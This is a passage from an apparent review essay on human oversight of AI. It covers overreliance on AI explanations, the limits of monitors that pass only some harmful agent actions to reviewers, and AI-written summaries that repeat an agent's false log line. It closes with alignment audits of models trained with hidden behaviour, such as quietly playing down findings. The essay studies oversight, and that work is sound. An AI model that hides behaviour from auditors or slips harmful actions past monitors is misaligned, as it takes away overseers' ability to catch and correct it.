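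Clinical data give some support to this worry. Campagner and colleagues analysed seven medical case studies and describe a "dominance trap", in which a large advantage for the AI can prevent synergy because people stop correcting it. Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that teams lose most where the AI is better is consistent with this. Incentives may add to the problem. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, whose research is described in Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, argue that motivating people to oversee an AI system well becomes harder and more expensive as the system becomes more reliable.

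Explanations may also have less to reveal as an AI tool matures. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern that people can learn, from random ones, which don't. If all of an AI's errors are random and it is more accurate on average than the person, the most accurate policy is to follow it every time, and no explanation can improve on that. Developers can find and fix many systematic errors, such as mistaking calcifications for blood, so a mature tool's remaining mistakes might be harder to recognise. But a new scanner or a different group of patients can introduce systematic errors at any time.

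Synergy is still possible with a strong AI if the person makes different mistakes. Campagner and colleagues found that it can occur despite automation bias when human and AI errors are unrelated enough. The radiologist can read the patient's history, talk to the emergency doctor and compare the scan with last year's, while the tool has only the image. On that view, she adds most where she has information the tool lacks. A note that the tool wasn't given the patient's record of brain surgery might therefore help her more than an explanation of why it classified the bright patch as blood.

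## What helps a person catch an AI's mistakes?

The radiologist can respond to a note about missing surgical history by looking the history up, but most explanations give her nothing so easy to check. According to the main account of why explanations fail, people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, and they check for errors only when checking is easy.

People often don't read an AI's explanation at all. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict whether university students would drop out, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. In one task, they hid an instruction in the explanation telling participants to pick the wrong answer, and 87% missed it. The task was easy and the AI agreed with everyone's first answer, so skipping the explanation was fairly sensible. Across all tasks,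 people spent about 46% less time on their final decision when the AI agreed with them. An explanation is therefore unlikely to help when the person and the AI have made the same mistake.

### When is an answer cheap to check?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. Suppose an AI says that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, a person must either trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI draws the path, she can check whether it crosses a wall. Highlighted words in a film review, by contrast, show what influenced the AI's verdict but don't settle whether the review is positive.

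Fok and Weld sorted 29 comparisons from earlier studies by whether the AI's explanation let the person verify its answer. In the five where it did, the team beat both the person alone and the AI alone. The team also did so in three of the other 24, but in those three it did just as well when the person saw only the AI's answer and confidence. The split is clean, but Fok and Weld judged for themselves which explanations allowed verification, after the results were known.

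Fok and Weld think faithfulness matters much less for a single decision than for debugging. If the CT tool marks a patch that is plainly fresh blood, the radiologist can confirm the bleed even if the tool actually based its score on the type of scanner. An explanation can also expose an obviously bad reason, as when a lung cancer tool highlights something outside the lung, but they expect this to help only occasionally. An AI can be wrong for a believable reason or right for a bad one, and a person who spots a bad reason still has to find the answer herself.

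Checking often works in only one direction. If a path crosses a wall, a person can tell that the path is bad, but not whether the maze has a good one. The CT tool has a similar problem with missed bleeds. The radiologist can check a flag quickly by looking at the marked patch, but an unflagged scan has no patch, so the radiologist can rule out a bleed only by reading the whole scan.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) also gives verification priority over explaining black boxes after the fact. Verification here mainly means that experts test and certify a system's predictions, which is close to Durán and Jongsma's case for trusting evidence of reliability.

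### The maze experiments

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) propose that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefits. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance when it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone. They tested this in five experiments with 731 people.

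Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone in pilot studies. Some participants also saw the AI's path.

| What the researchers changed | Effect on overreliance |
|---|---|
| Added a highlighted path in small and medium mazes | No clear change |
| Added a highlighted path in large mazes (50 by 50 squares) | Fell |
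| Replaced the highlighted path with written directions ("left, up, right...") | Rose |
| Turned the path blue after it crossed a wall | Fell to 0%, in a group of 15 people |
| Raised the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents | Fell |

In the large mazes, the highlighted path also made people more accurate. The written directions contained the same information but took so much work to follow that people relied on the AI about as much as they did with no explanation. This result fits the effort account and is evidence against the idea that any explanation makes people trust an AI more.

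The mazes were an ideal case because the AI's path visibly crossed a wall whenever the AI was wrong. A heatmap has no comparable sign of error. In *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), 95 people judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective, a question that no short text can settle. Written reasoning from GPT-4 increased overreliance and reduced underreliance (failing to follow correct advice), but had no significant effect on accuracy. Professional tutors took 10.3 seconds per item with the reasoning and 5.9 seconds with only the AI's verdict.

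### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing makes it harder to accept an AI's answer without thinking. For example, a person might have to make her own decision first, or wait before seeing the explanation. In a 2021 experiment, Buçinca and colleagues compared three such designs with ordinary explanations. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, the designs reduced reliance on the AI's wrong answers but also on its right ones. People performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a hospital that chose its software by user satisfaction might reject the more effective design.

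Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer has had mixed results elsewhere. Spillner and colleagues cite one study in which it made people less likely to agree with the AI and another in which it improved the team's performance. Agreeing less helps only if the person disagrees when the AI is wrong. Deciding first also slows the work. If recording a first reading takes 20 seconds, a radiologist with 60 scans loses 20 minutes of her shift.

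### Evidence for and against

In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed "evaluative AI", which presents evidence for and against several possible answers instead of recommending one, and leaves the decision to the person. For a bright patch on a CT scan, it might list the evidence for and against fresh blood, and do the same for a calcification. Fok and Weld think this could stop people from fixating on the AI's answer by keeping them active in the decision, but warn that it takes more mental effort.

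The most relevant experimental evidence is only partly encouraging. In a study by Bansal and colleagues, people who saw reasons for two answers agreed less often with the AI when its confidence was low, but they were not significantly more accurate. A large fact-checking study, described next, tested a two-sided design and a simpler one that presents evidence without arguing for a conclusion.

### The fact-checking study

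"Amplified oversight" means using AI to help people supervise other AI systems, including systems that may be more capable than the people. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues studied it at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). Online workers judged whether each of 1,918 sentences from real Gemini answers was accurate, and trained fact-checkers had supplied the correct labels.

The researchers also built an AI fact-checker. It splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict. They used the share of valid runs that gave this verdict as the AI's confidence, which was fairly well calibrated.

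The AI was 87.7% accurate, compared with 75.1% for individual workers and 80.6% for a majority vote among several workers. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Using the workers' vote on these 280 sentences and the AI's answers on the rest gave 89.3% accuracy, better than either alone. This gain may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy.

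They then tested whether AI assistance could help people with the difficult sentences. They compared unassisted work with nine forms of assistance, with a different group of about 72 people for each. The table shows the main results for the 280 sentences. "AI right" means that the AI's verdict was correct, whether or not participants saw it.

| What people saw | Accuracy when AI right | Accuracy when AI wrong |
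|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0%, no clear change |
| Verdict only | Higher | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Higher | Lower |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Lower |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 84% | Lower |
| Two opposing arguments ("debate") | No clear change | No clear change |

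The most complete explanations, which included quotations, reasoning and a verdict, led people to follow the AI's verdicts more often, whether they were correct or not. People given these explanations were 69.8% accurate overall, which implies that they got only about 45% right when the AI was wrong. Showing people quotations without the AI's conclusions raised overall accuracy from 67.3% to 73.3%. It was the only assistance that helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong.

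This fits the verification account well, since a quotation from a reliable website can settle whether a sentence is true. The debate format avoided overreliance but didn't help, perhaps because people had to read twice as much text and ignored it. Nobody had trained the AI to argue for both sides, so a better version of Miller's proposal might still help. Every form of assistance made people slower.

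The case for quotations is weaker than these figures suggest. Quotations were the only one of the nine forms to improve overall accuracy significantly, and with nine comparisons, one result at p = 0.023 could be luck. A follow-up combined the AI's confident verdicts with votes from workers who saw quotations and reached 91.3% accuracy, but it was open to people from the earlier rounds, who had already practised the task.

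Practice mattered a great deal. In a later round, unassisted workers got 74.1% of the difficult sentences right, and quotations no longer gave a significant advantage. Seeing everything, including verdicts and confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0%. Jain and colleagues call successful teamwork a "moving target" for this reason. For example, a screen that helps a trainee radiologist could distract her after a year of practice.

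### Showing confidence or acting on it

In the fact-checking study, showing people the AI's confidence didn't prevent overreliance. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its verdict with a confidence score did worse than unassisted people, even though the score was fairly accurate and the AI was unsure in all of these cases. Using the same score to decide which sentences needed human attention improved the results.

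A likely reason is that a label like "62% confident" doesn't help anyone find the right answer. A radiologist can use it to decide which scans deserve a longer look, but she still has to know where to look. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites other studies in which estimates of correctness or uncertainty did help people judge when to follow an AI. For either use, someone has to check the calibration on the hospital's own patients, because people would be least likely to question the errors the tool made with high confidence.

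### Warning people about weaknesses

A radiologist who knows that an AI tool often mistakes calcifications for blood should be better at catching that error. In interviews reported in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), participants suggested that documented failure cases could give people an intuitive sense of a model's limits. These comments don't show that people caught more errors.

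Experiments have found that information about an AI system's performance can lead people to rely on it either more or less. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) had people examine an AI system's performance as if they were debugging it. This was expected to help them rely on the AI more appropriately, but it didn't. The paper warns that people who learn about an AI's weaknesses may focus too much on them and underestimate it.

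*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) describes an older experiment in which people who saw a decision aid make errors came to distrust even reliable aids, unless they had read why the aid might err, for example because the shading of a tree can look like a person. People who had read such an explanation relied on the aid more. Explaining a weakness can apparently make an error seem excusable.

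Warnings tied to a particular case seem more promising than general ones, but these experiments didn't test them. A general warning such as "This tool has trouble with blurred images" gives the radiologist a reason to doubt every scan a little, while "This scan is blurred, and the tool misses more bleeds on blurred scans" would give her a reason to doubt that scan in particular.

### Separate advice from each data source

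Many AI systems combine several kinds of data, such as images and written records, into one recommendation. Showing what the system concluded from each source could reveal a conflict that the combined answer hides. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested this in the used-car experiment from the previous section. The 240 participants judged whether asking prices were reasonable. Half saw only the AI's overall advice, while the others also saw its separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the car's specifications.

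The researchers chose the cars so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two verdicts agreed. Agreement was therefore no evidence that the advice was correct.

| | Followed correct advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts agreed, hidden | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Verdicts agreed, shown | 80.0% | 25.0% |
| Verdicts disagreed, hidden | 68.8% | 46.2% |
| Verdicts disagreed, shown | 69.4% | 46.7% |

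People treated agreement between the two verdicts as confirmation and did nothing with disagreement, which was the information the design was supposed to provide. But nobody had told them what a conflict meant, and they got no feedback to learn from. Agreement might also be a useful sign in a real system, but here both verdicts came from the same language model, which could easily make the same mistake twice. The paper suggests showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, and explaining the conflict. Both ideas still need testing.

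### Paying for careful review

A person can overrely on an AI without misjudging its accuracy. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, describe someone who gains $\gamma$ for a correct decision, loses $\beta$ for a wrong one and spends effort worth $\lambda$ if she works out the answer herself. If $P_{AI}$ and $P_H$ are the chances that the AI and the person are right, she does best for herself by accepting the AI's answer whenever

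$$P_{AI}\ge P_H-\frac{\lambda}{\gamma+\beta}$$

Suppose a radiologist gains 10 points for a correct reading, loses 10 for an error, and loses 1 for the effort of reading a scan carefully. Reading it herself is then worthwhile for her only if she is more than 1/20, or 5 percentage points, more likely to be right than the tool. If she would be right 92% of the time and the tool 88%, she does better for herself by accepting the tool's answer, but the patient would be better off if she read the scan.

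Overreliance is different from following a tool that is better than the person using it. Fok and Weld propose judging reliance by whether the person followed the judgment she could expect to be more accurate, her own or the AI's, since even a sensible policy sometimes produces a wrong answer. By that standard, a radiologist who follows a far more accurate tool relies on it appropriately even on a scan it gets wrong, but the tired radiologist in the example is overrelying.

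Holstein and colleagues tried to correct the incentive by paying people a bonus for solving a case correctly on their own. They gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. One group earned 6 pence per correct answer. The other two groups earned 3 pence per correct answer plus the bonus. One of these groups could earn a 3 pence bonus on any image, and the other could earn a 6 pence bonus only on images where the AI was unsure.

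| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus when AI unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer outright | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Overall accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced how often people accepted the AI's answer outright. But many people who chose to solve an image entered the AI's answer anyway, and some admitted doing so for the money. The targeted bonus increased mental effort and slowed people down. On images where people usually beat the AI, it raised accuracy from 49.9% to 57.3%, but people became less willing to accept the AI's answer where the AI was better.

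The evidence for a gain in accuracy is weaker than Holstein and colleagues suggest. They report the one-point overall gain as highly significant, but with 60 people per group, a difference that small relative to the spread of scores would normally be well within what chance could produce. The significance probably comes from how they weighted participants in the analysis.

Financial incentives haven't worked consistently in other studies either. They reduced overreliance in the maze tasks, but when Jain and colleagues offered fact-checkers double pay for reaching 80% accuracy, the offer neither significantly improved accuracy nor reduced overreliance. Extra motivation may help most when a person has a practical way to find the error.

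### A redesigned screen for the CT tool

Suppose the hospital wants a screen that helps the radiologist catch the tool's errors without leading her to reject too much of its correct advice. When she opens a scan, she first sees only the images and the patient's history, and clicks "bleed", "no bleed" or "unsure". Her answer isn't fully independent of the tool, because a scan at the top of the worklist was probably flagged, but she hasn't yet seen the score or the suspect region.

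The tool's result then appears. If it flagged the scan, one click takes her to the relevant slices, with the marked region beside the unmarked image and any earlier scan of the same patient. The screen includes no written argument that the marked region is blood. If the scan is blurred or the patient has had brain surgery, a short note gives the tool's error rate for such cases. Low-confidence scans go to a second reader when one is available.

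| Choice | Evidence behind it | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Make a flag quick to check against the image | Good in mazes, promising in fact-checking, untested on CT in these studies | She may overlook other parts of the scan |
| Leave out written arguments | Fairly good, since they increased overreliance in tutoring and fact-checking | She may reject more correct advice |
| Ask for her reading first | Reduces overreliance in experiments, with mixed effects on accuracy | Time, and more rejection of correct advice |
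| Send unsure cases to a second reader | One large fact-checking study supports dividing work by confidence | Staff time, and it fails if confidence is badly calibrated |
| Warn her when a known weakness applies | Weak and conflicting | She may distrust the tool too much or excuse its errors |
| Show conflicts between data sources but not agreement | One experiment found harm from showing agreement, but showing only conflicts is untested | She may ignore the conflict |
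| Pay a bonus for independent readings | Mixed, so the hospital should probably leave it out | Gaming and slower work |

The AI's mistakes are hardest to catch in scans it didn't flag. The screen should label these scans "not flagged" instead of "clear", and the radiologist needs enough time to read them in full. The tool could also show the region that came closest to triggering a flag, which would make some misses quicker to spot. But if that region turns out to be harmless, she might feel reassured about the rest of the brain.

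The hospital could compare the old and new screens on past scans by measuring the two reliance rates from the previous section and the time each reading takes. The hospital should repeat the comparison after radiologists have used the new screen for several months, because practice changed the results in fact-checking.

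## What must people understand when an AI teammate acts on its own?

On the redesigned screen, nothing happens to a scan until the radiologist decides, but an agent that acts on its own doesn't wait for her. Suppose the hospital lets the CT tool run the emergency imaging queue overnight, reordering scans, fetching earlier images, drafting reports and paging the neurosurgeon on call. If it confuses two patients with the same surname at the start, each later step can look sensible and still harm someone. To prevent that, the overseer has to know what the agent is doing and what it will do next, early enough to intervene.

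### Situation awareness and agent transparency

Pilots and control-room operators have had this problem with automation for decades. Researchers who study them use the term situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley divided into three levels: perceiving what is going on, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. Experimenters typically measure it by pausing a simulation, blanking the screen and asking the operator questions about the situation. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found that people with better situation awareness did moderately better at their tasks. This correlation doesn't show that awareness improves performance, since skilled operators may simply be better at both.

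*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Jessie Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that turns Endsley's levels into a list of what an agent should tell its teammate.

| What the agent reports | What this helps a person do | Example from the overnight queue |
|---|---|---|
| Its current state, goals and plans | Perceive | "Scan 14 is now second in the queue" |
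| Its reasons and constraints | Understand | "Probable bleed, and the surgeon is operating until 3:00" |
| Expected results and uncertainty | Project | "Will page the surgeon at 3:05, but the scan may be too blurred to trust" |

An agent can report any of these without the others. If the radiologist knows that the agent will page the surgeon at 3:05, she can stop the page without knowing the agent's reason, but a full explanation at 3:10 comes too late for her to stop it. Most of the explanations in earlier sections belong in the middle row, but an overseer of an agent may find the bottom row more useful.

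How much information an overseer needs changes during the task. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025), a paper on interface design, suggests that in familiar tasks people can infer an agent's intentions from its visible actions. Reasons and forecasts are more useful while the agent is planning or when the situation is uncertain.

Research on teamwork adds requirements for the agent itself. Observability means that teammates can see its relevant status and knowledge. Predictability means that they can anticipate its actions well enough to plan around them, and directability means that they can change what it does. Chen and colleagues note that the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, listed shortcomings in all three among the barriers to trusting autonomous systems. These requirements can also conflict with an agent's abilities. *Ten challenges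 for making automation a 'team player' in joint human-agent activity* (2020), a summary of a 2004 paper by Gary Klein and colleagues, notes that making an agent more adaptable might make it less predictable. Finding a new way around a busy surgeon, for example, could make an overnight agent both more useful and harder to supervise.

### Does transparency improve teamwork?

The military experiments that Chen and colleagues review are fairly encouraging. In one, participants watched for threats while keeping track of a robot that carried their squad's supplies. They understood and predicted the robot better when its display included forecasts as well as its state and reasons. In another, a software agent proposed plans for a group of unmanned vehicles. People accepted its good plans and rejected its bad ones most reliably when they saw the most information. In a repeat of that experiment, people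 again performed best with the most information, but they took longer to decide.

More information can also do harm. In one experiment, an agent called RoboLeader recommended route changes to people guiding a convoy of robotic vehicles. Some participants saw only the recommendation, some also saw a reason such as "Dense fog ahead", and others saw the reason and how old that information was, as in "Dense fog ahead, 1 hour". The reason alone made people less complacent and better at choosing routes. Adding the age of the information removed the benefit, perhaps because people couldn't tell whether fog reported an hour earlier was still there. In a second experiment, participants could also see information about both routes. The reasons no longer helped overall, and they hurt the performance of people prone to complacency.

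*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) shows that transparency can raise accuracy without making people better at catching errors. In the experiment, 131 students chose between two unmanned vehicles on 200 missions, with advice that was right 75% of the time. On half the missions, they also saw how the adviser had calculated its choice. This display exposed the adviser's mistakes. For example, if the adviser had overlooked rain on a vehicle's route, the rain symbol was missing from its chart. With the display, students accepted correct advice more often and decided faster, but they didn't reject wrong advice any more often. They also became more inclined to agree with the adviser.

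Fahimeh Rajabiyazdi's meta-analysis of ten studies did not establish that transparency improves task performance on average. The term covers everything from a fuel gauge to a page of reasoning, so transparency may still help in particular settings.

### The Minecraft experiments

Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, distinguished understanding an AI partner from working well with it. In the building game Minecraft, people worked with an AI partner that followed a decision tree, a branching set of rules. They saw either nothing about its rules, a short status note, or the whole tree with the active branch highlighted.

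In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play in each condition and answered questions every two minutes. Explanations didn't help them perceive what was happening, because they could already see both players' screens. The note and the tree both improved their understanding of the AI's decisions, but only the tree made them significantly better at predicting what the AI would do.

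In the second experiment, 30 people had to build an 89-piece house with the AI as fast as possible. The AI gathered materials and made parts, but only the person could build. Paleja and colleagues split participants into 13 novices and 17 experts based on how fast they had built the same house alone.

| What people saw | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Status note | Faster than with no explanation | Slower with explanations, taking the note and the tree together |
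| Full decision tree | No clear gain over no explanation, and slower than with the note | See above |

The explanation that best helped people predict the AI's actions when they only had to watch gave no benefit when they also had to build a house. Paleja and colleagues think experts spent more time reading it than the extra understanding saved them. The AI was designed to be helpful, so an experienced player could probably guess what it would do. Experts were also slower when the display included the AI's guess about what they were doing.

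The researchers split participants into novices and experts after looking at the data, and the groups were small, so the result needs repeating. The study also measured speed with a partner that worked as intended. If the AI had begun gathering the wrong materials, the experts who read the tree might have noticed first. Participants rated the partner with the full tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the one without explanations, although the tree didn't help them build faster.

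### Showing a few telling moments

A status note covers only the present. Before leaving an agent alone overnight, the hospital would also want to know its policy, the rule it uses to choose an action in every situation. Nobody can watch the agent in every situation, so researchers make policy summaries, which show its behavior in a few selected moments.

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, introduced a method that selects moments where the choice of action matters most. A common way to calculate the importance of a state $s$ is

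$$I(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent expects if it takes action $a$ and then carries on as usual. Suppose an agent playing Pac-Man reaches a junction beside a ghost. If the best turn is worth 300 points and the worst −200, the junction scores 500. An empty corridor where the options are worth 52 and 50 scores 2. The software picks the highest-scoring moments and plays a short clip around each.

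People who saw these clips judged agents' abilities more accurately than people who saw baseline summaries. A version that chose more varied moments worked even better. In later tests with Pac-Man agents, the choice of moments strongly affected how well people understood the agents, while adding heatmaps had mixed results.

Because the importance scores come from the agent's own estimates, the method can miss mistakes that overseers need to see. An agent that has confused two patients may give that moment a low score, and the clip won't appear. *I Don't Think So* (2021) warns that summaries can also make agents of very different ability look alike, because the agents may act similarly in the moments that matter most. It proposes showing where two agents disagree, which would suit a hospital deciding whether to install an update.

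The viewer also has to guess what the agent would do in situations the clips don't show. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) models two ways of doing this. One person might assume that the agent repeats what it did in the most similar clip, while another might infer the agent's goals and predict from those. A set of clips that helps one of them predict the agent well could mislead the other.

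A written summary can directly describe patterns in an agent's behaviour. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) recorded 50 runs of an agent in a simple grid world, converted every observation and action into words, and had GPT-4 Turbo summarise them. One agent had to unlock a door. According to the summary, it turned towards the nearest key or door and usually finished in 15 to 25 steps; the true average was 20.25. The summaries largely matched those of six experts. Users preferred them to video highlights and were at least as good at identifying agents from them. However, these agents operated on small grids, and a summary can't include details lost in the conversion to words.

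### What supervisors of language-model agents see

Language-model agents already produce text, so their supervisors have no shortage of records.

| Record | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | What the agent intends to do | The agent may abandon it when something unexpected happens |
| Log of actions | What the agent did | Too long to read, and often silent on reasons |
| Chain of thought | Reasons, as the model wrote them | It may leave out what drove the action |
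| Finished work, such as a code change | Something to test or inspect | It doesn't show side effects along the way |
| Summary by another model | A short version of the rest | It may omit the step that mattered |

Together, these cover all three levels of Chen and colleagues' model, so the radiologist could in principle learn what the overnight agent did, why, and what it planned next. But she would have to read it all while also reporting her own scans.

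### Deciding when to let an agent act

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied delegation in a trivia tournament. Twenty-three experienced players formed nine teams and chose teammates from 16 AI agents, built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one phase, an agent could interrupt a question and answer before its team saw the answer. A correct answer earned the team 10 points, while a wrong one given too early lost it 5 and shut the whole team out of the question. Between questions, a team could mute an agent for the rest of the game.

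The teams had to compare an agent with its human teammates as well as decide whether it was good. An agent that is right 60% of the time gains an average of 4 points per early answer (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4), but muting it still makes sense if its human teammates would have earned more on the same questions.

Eight of the nine teams scored higher by muting agents than they would have by leaving them on, according to the researchers' estimates. They achieved 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight, but only 9% of the 387 decisions came at the best moment, while 73% came too late and 18% too early. The early decisions came about ten questions too soon in a twenty-question game, so those teams lost a lot of useful help.

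The comparison with perfect foresight is harsh, because a team usually has to see an agent fail before it has grounds to mute it, so some delay is to be expected. The agents' stated confidence didn't help much. One agent interrupted a question after a few words about a man in a multicoloured top hat to answer "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team muted the agent at once.

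These players found out within seconds whether an agent was right, and its recent accuracy best predicted whether they muted it. But the hospital may not discover for days that its overnight agent put a patient too far down the queue. The players often reacted late even with immediate feedback, and would probably react later without it.

### Twice as much code to review

Software companies have gone further than most in letting AI act and having people check the results. Developers propose changes to a program through pull requests, which colleagues can review before the changes go in. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and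 the company labelled about 90% of changes as AI-authored.

The number of changes grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median change also grew, from 35 lines to 61. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

The table shows how much unreviewed code this adds up to, which the percentages alone do not. It applies He and colleagues' shares to the growth in volume, starting from 100 changes in early 2025.

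| Type of human review | Early 2025 | April 2026, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without comment | 50 | 145 |
| None | 11 | 100 |
| **Total** | **100** | **310** |

People reviewed more changes than before, but they approved most of the extra ones without comment. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled. This is only a rough measure of attention, because a reviewer can read a change carefully and still approve it silently. Still, it looks as though reviewers could give only a fixed amount of close attention and were already giving all of it.

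AI-authored changes drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to completion than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, so reviewers weren't simply approving AI's work without scrutiny. Human review thinned out because there was so much more to review.

The company didn't see an obvious drop in quality. Developers reversed no greater share of changes than before, and bug fixes soon after AI-authored changes didn't increase. Much of the lost review may not have been catching serious faults anyway. Or the harm may not have shown up yet, since developers won't reverse a change over a fault they haven't noticed. Review also spreads knowledge of the code, and a company might not notice that loss until something breaks and no employee understands the part that broke. The measures in He et al. can't distinguish these explanations.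 The study also covers only one company, which was unusually keen on AI.

Public code shows a similar but less clear pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. A human other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of changes without visible AI involvement. The rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for changes with visible AI involvement, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor, so a few prolific accounts may explain it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

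*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source changes made by people using AI closed without explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got these changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. The pattern was reversed for changes people wrote without AI. This is worrying because people unfamiliar with a codebase would seem to need more checking.

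### From approving steps to supervising exceptions

A person who must approve every step of an agent's work will face the same shortage of attention sooner. The alternative is to let the agent proceed and call on her only for exceptions, such as irreversible actions or anything odd that a monitor finds. Late in He and colleagues' study, the company began using AI review and automatic approval for some changes.

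A made-up example shows why an overseer might review only the actions a monitor flags. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, 10 of which would cause harm. If the overseer spends 10 seconds reviewing each action, she needs almost three hours, and at that speed she might stop 3 of the 10. If a monitor instead sends her only 50 actions, including 8 of the harmful ones, she can spend two minutes on each, finish in 100 minutes and perhaps stop 7.

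If the monitor passes on only 4 of the harmful actions, she can stop at most 4, and she has no direct way to tell that it missed the others. She still spends 100 minutes on 50 alerts. Finding fewer real problems could even persuade her that the agent has improved. To supervise by exception, she therefore needs to understand the rule that decides which actions she sees, rather than each individual action. He and colleagues recommend that organisations decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer look at.

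### When an AI summarises an AI

Another model increasingly applies that rule or writes the account that the overseer reads. In the survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand changes or guide their review, and 25% used it to decide which changes deserved their attention. If one model writes the code, a second explains it and a third flags the risky parts, the developer is judging the code through other models' descriptions of it. If she asks yet another model to check the summary, she has to check that model's output too.

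The best argument for such layers is that without them there would often be no review at all. No one at He and colleagues' company was going to read the extra changes closely. A model can read every line of a log and compare thousands of runs, which would reveal patterns that no person could find. The overseer can check a model's summary if each claim links to the place in the record that supports it. One developer in the survey checked AI review comments against the lines of code they were attached to. In the fact-checking study, people did better with quotations they could judge for themselves than with the AI's conclusions.

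Links help her check what a summary contains, but not what it leaves out. If the summary doesn't mention that the overnight agent merged two patients' records, she would have to read the whole log to find out, which the summary was supposed to spare her. An agent's own text can also mislead the model that summarises it. If the log contains the false line "identity confirmed", the summary may repeat it.

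Extra layers add less protection if the models miss the same errors. Two checkers that each miss 20% of errors would together miss only 4% if their misses were independent, but still 20% if they missed the same ones. In the second case, the overseer may feel safer because two systems agreed. Gor and colleagues found signs of this in a phase of the tournament where teams saw two agents' suggestions after making their own guess. When one agent repeated the team's wrong answer, teams failed to switch to the other agent's correct answer 64.5% of the time.

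The regress has to end in something other than another model's opinion. For code, that can be the result of running a test. For the overnight queue, it could be the patients' confirmed diagnoses, or a radiologist who reads the original log for a random sample of actions that the monitor didn't flag. In the example above, suppose that over 20 days she reads 50 such actions a day. She would expect to find about 2 harmful ones in total with the good monitor and about 6 with the bad one. Because of chance, a month might not be enough to tell the monitors apart with confidence. At two minutes per action, the sample would also double the time she spends on oversight, so a hospital that wants to save her time will be tempted to hand the sample to a model as well.

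## Do tools that read a model's internals help auditors?

A random sample of the overnight agent's log can show the radiologist what it did last month, but not what it would do in a situation that hasn't come up yet. Suppose the language model that drafts the agent's reports plays down a finding whenever the referring doctor writes that the scan is probably normal. Someone could read hundreds of drafts without noticing. In an alignment audit, an auditor looks for hidden or unintended behaviour like this, usually before a developer releases a model, and may have days to spend on it. Tools that read a model's activations have sometimes helped in published tests, but auditors have generally done better with black-box tools that prompt the model in unusual ways.

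To test an auditor's tools, researchers need a model whose faults they already know. In an auditing game, they train an unwanted behaviour into a model and challenge auditors to find it without telling them what it is. The researchers can then compare how often auditors succeed with different tools.

### Four human teams

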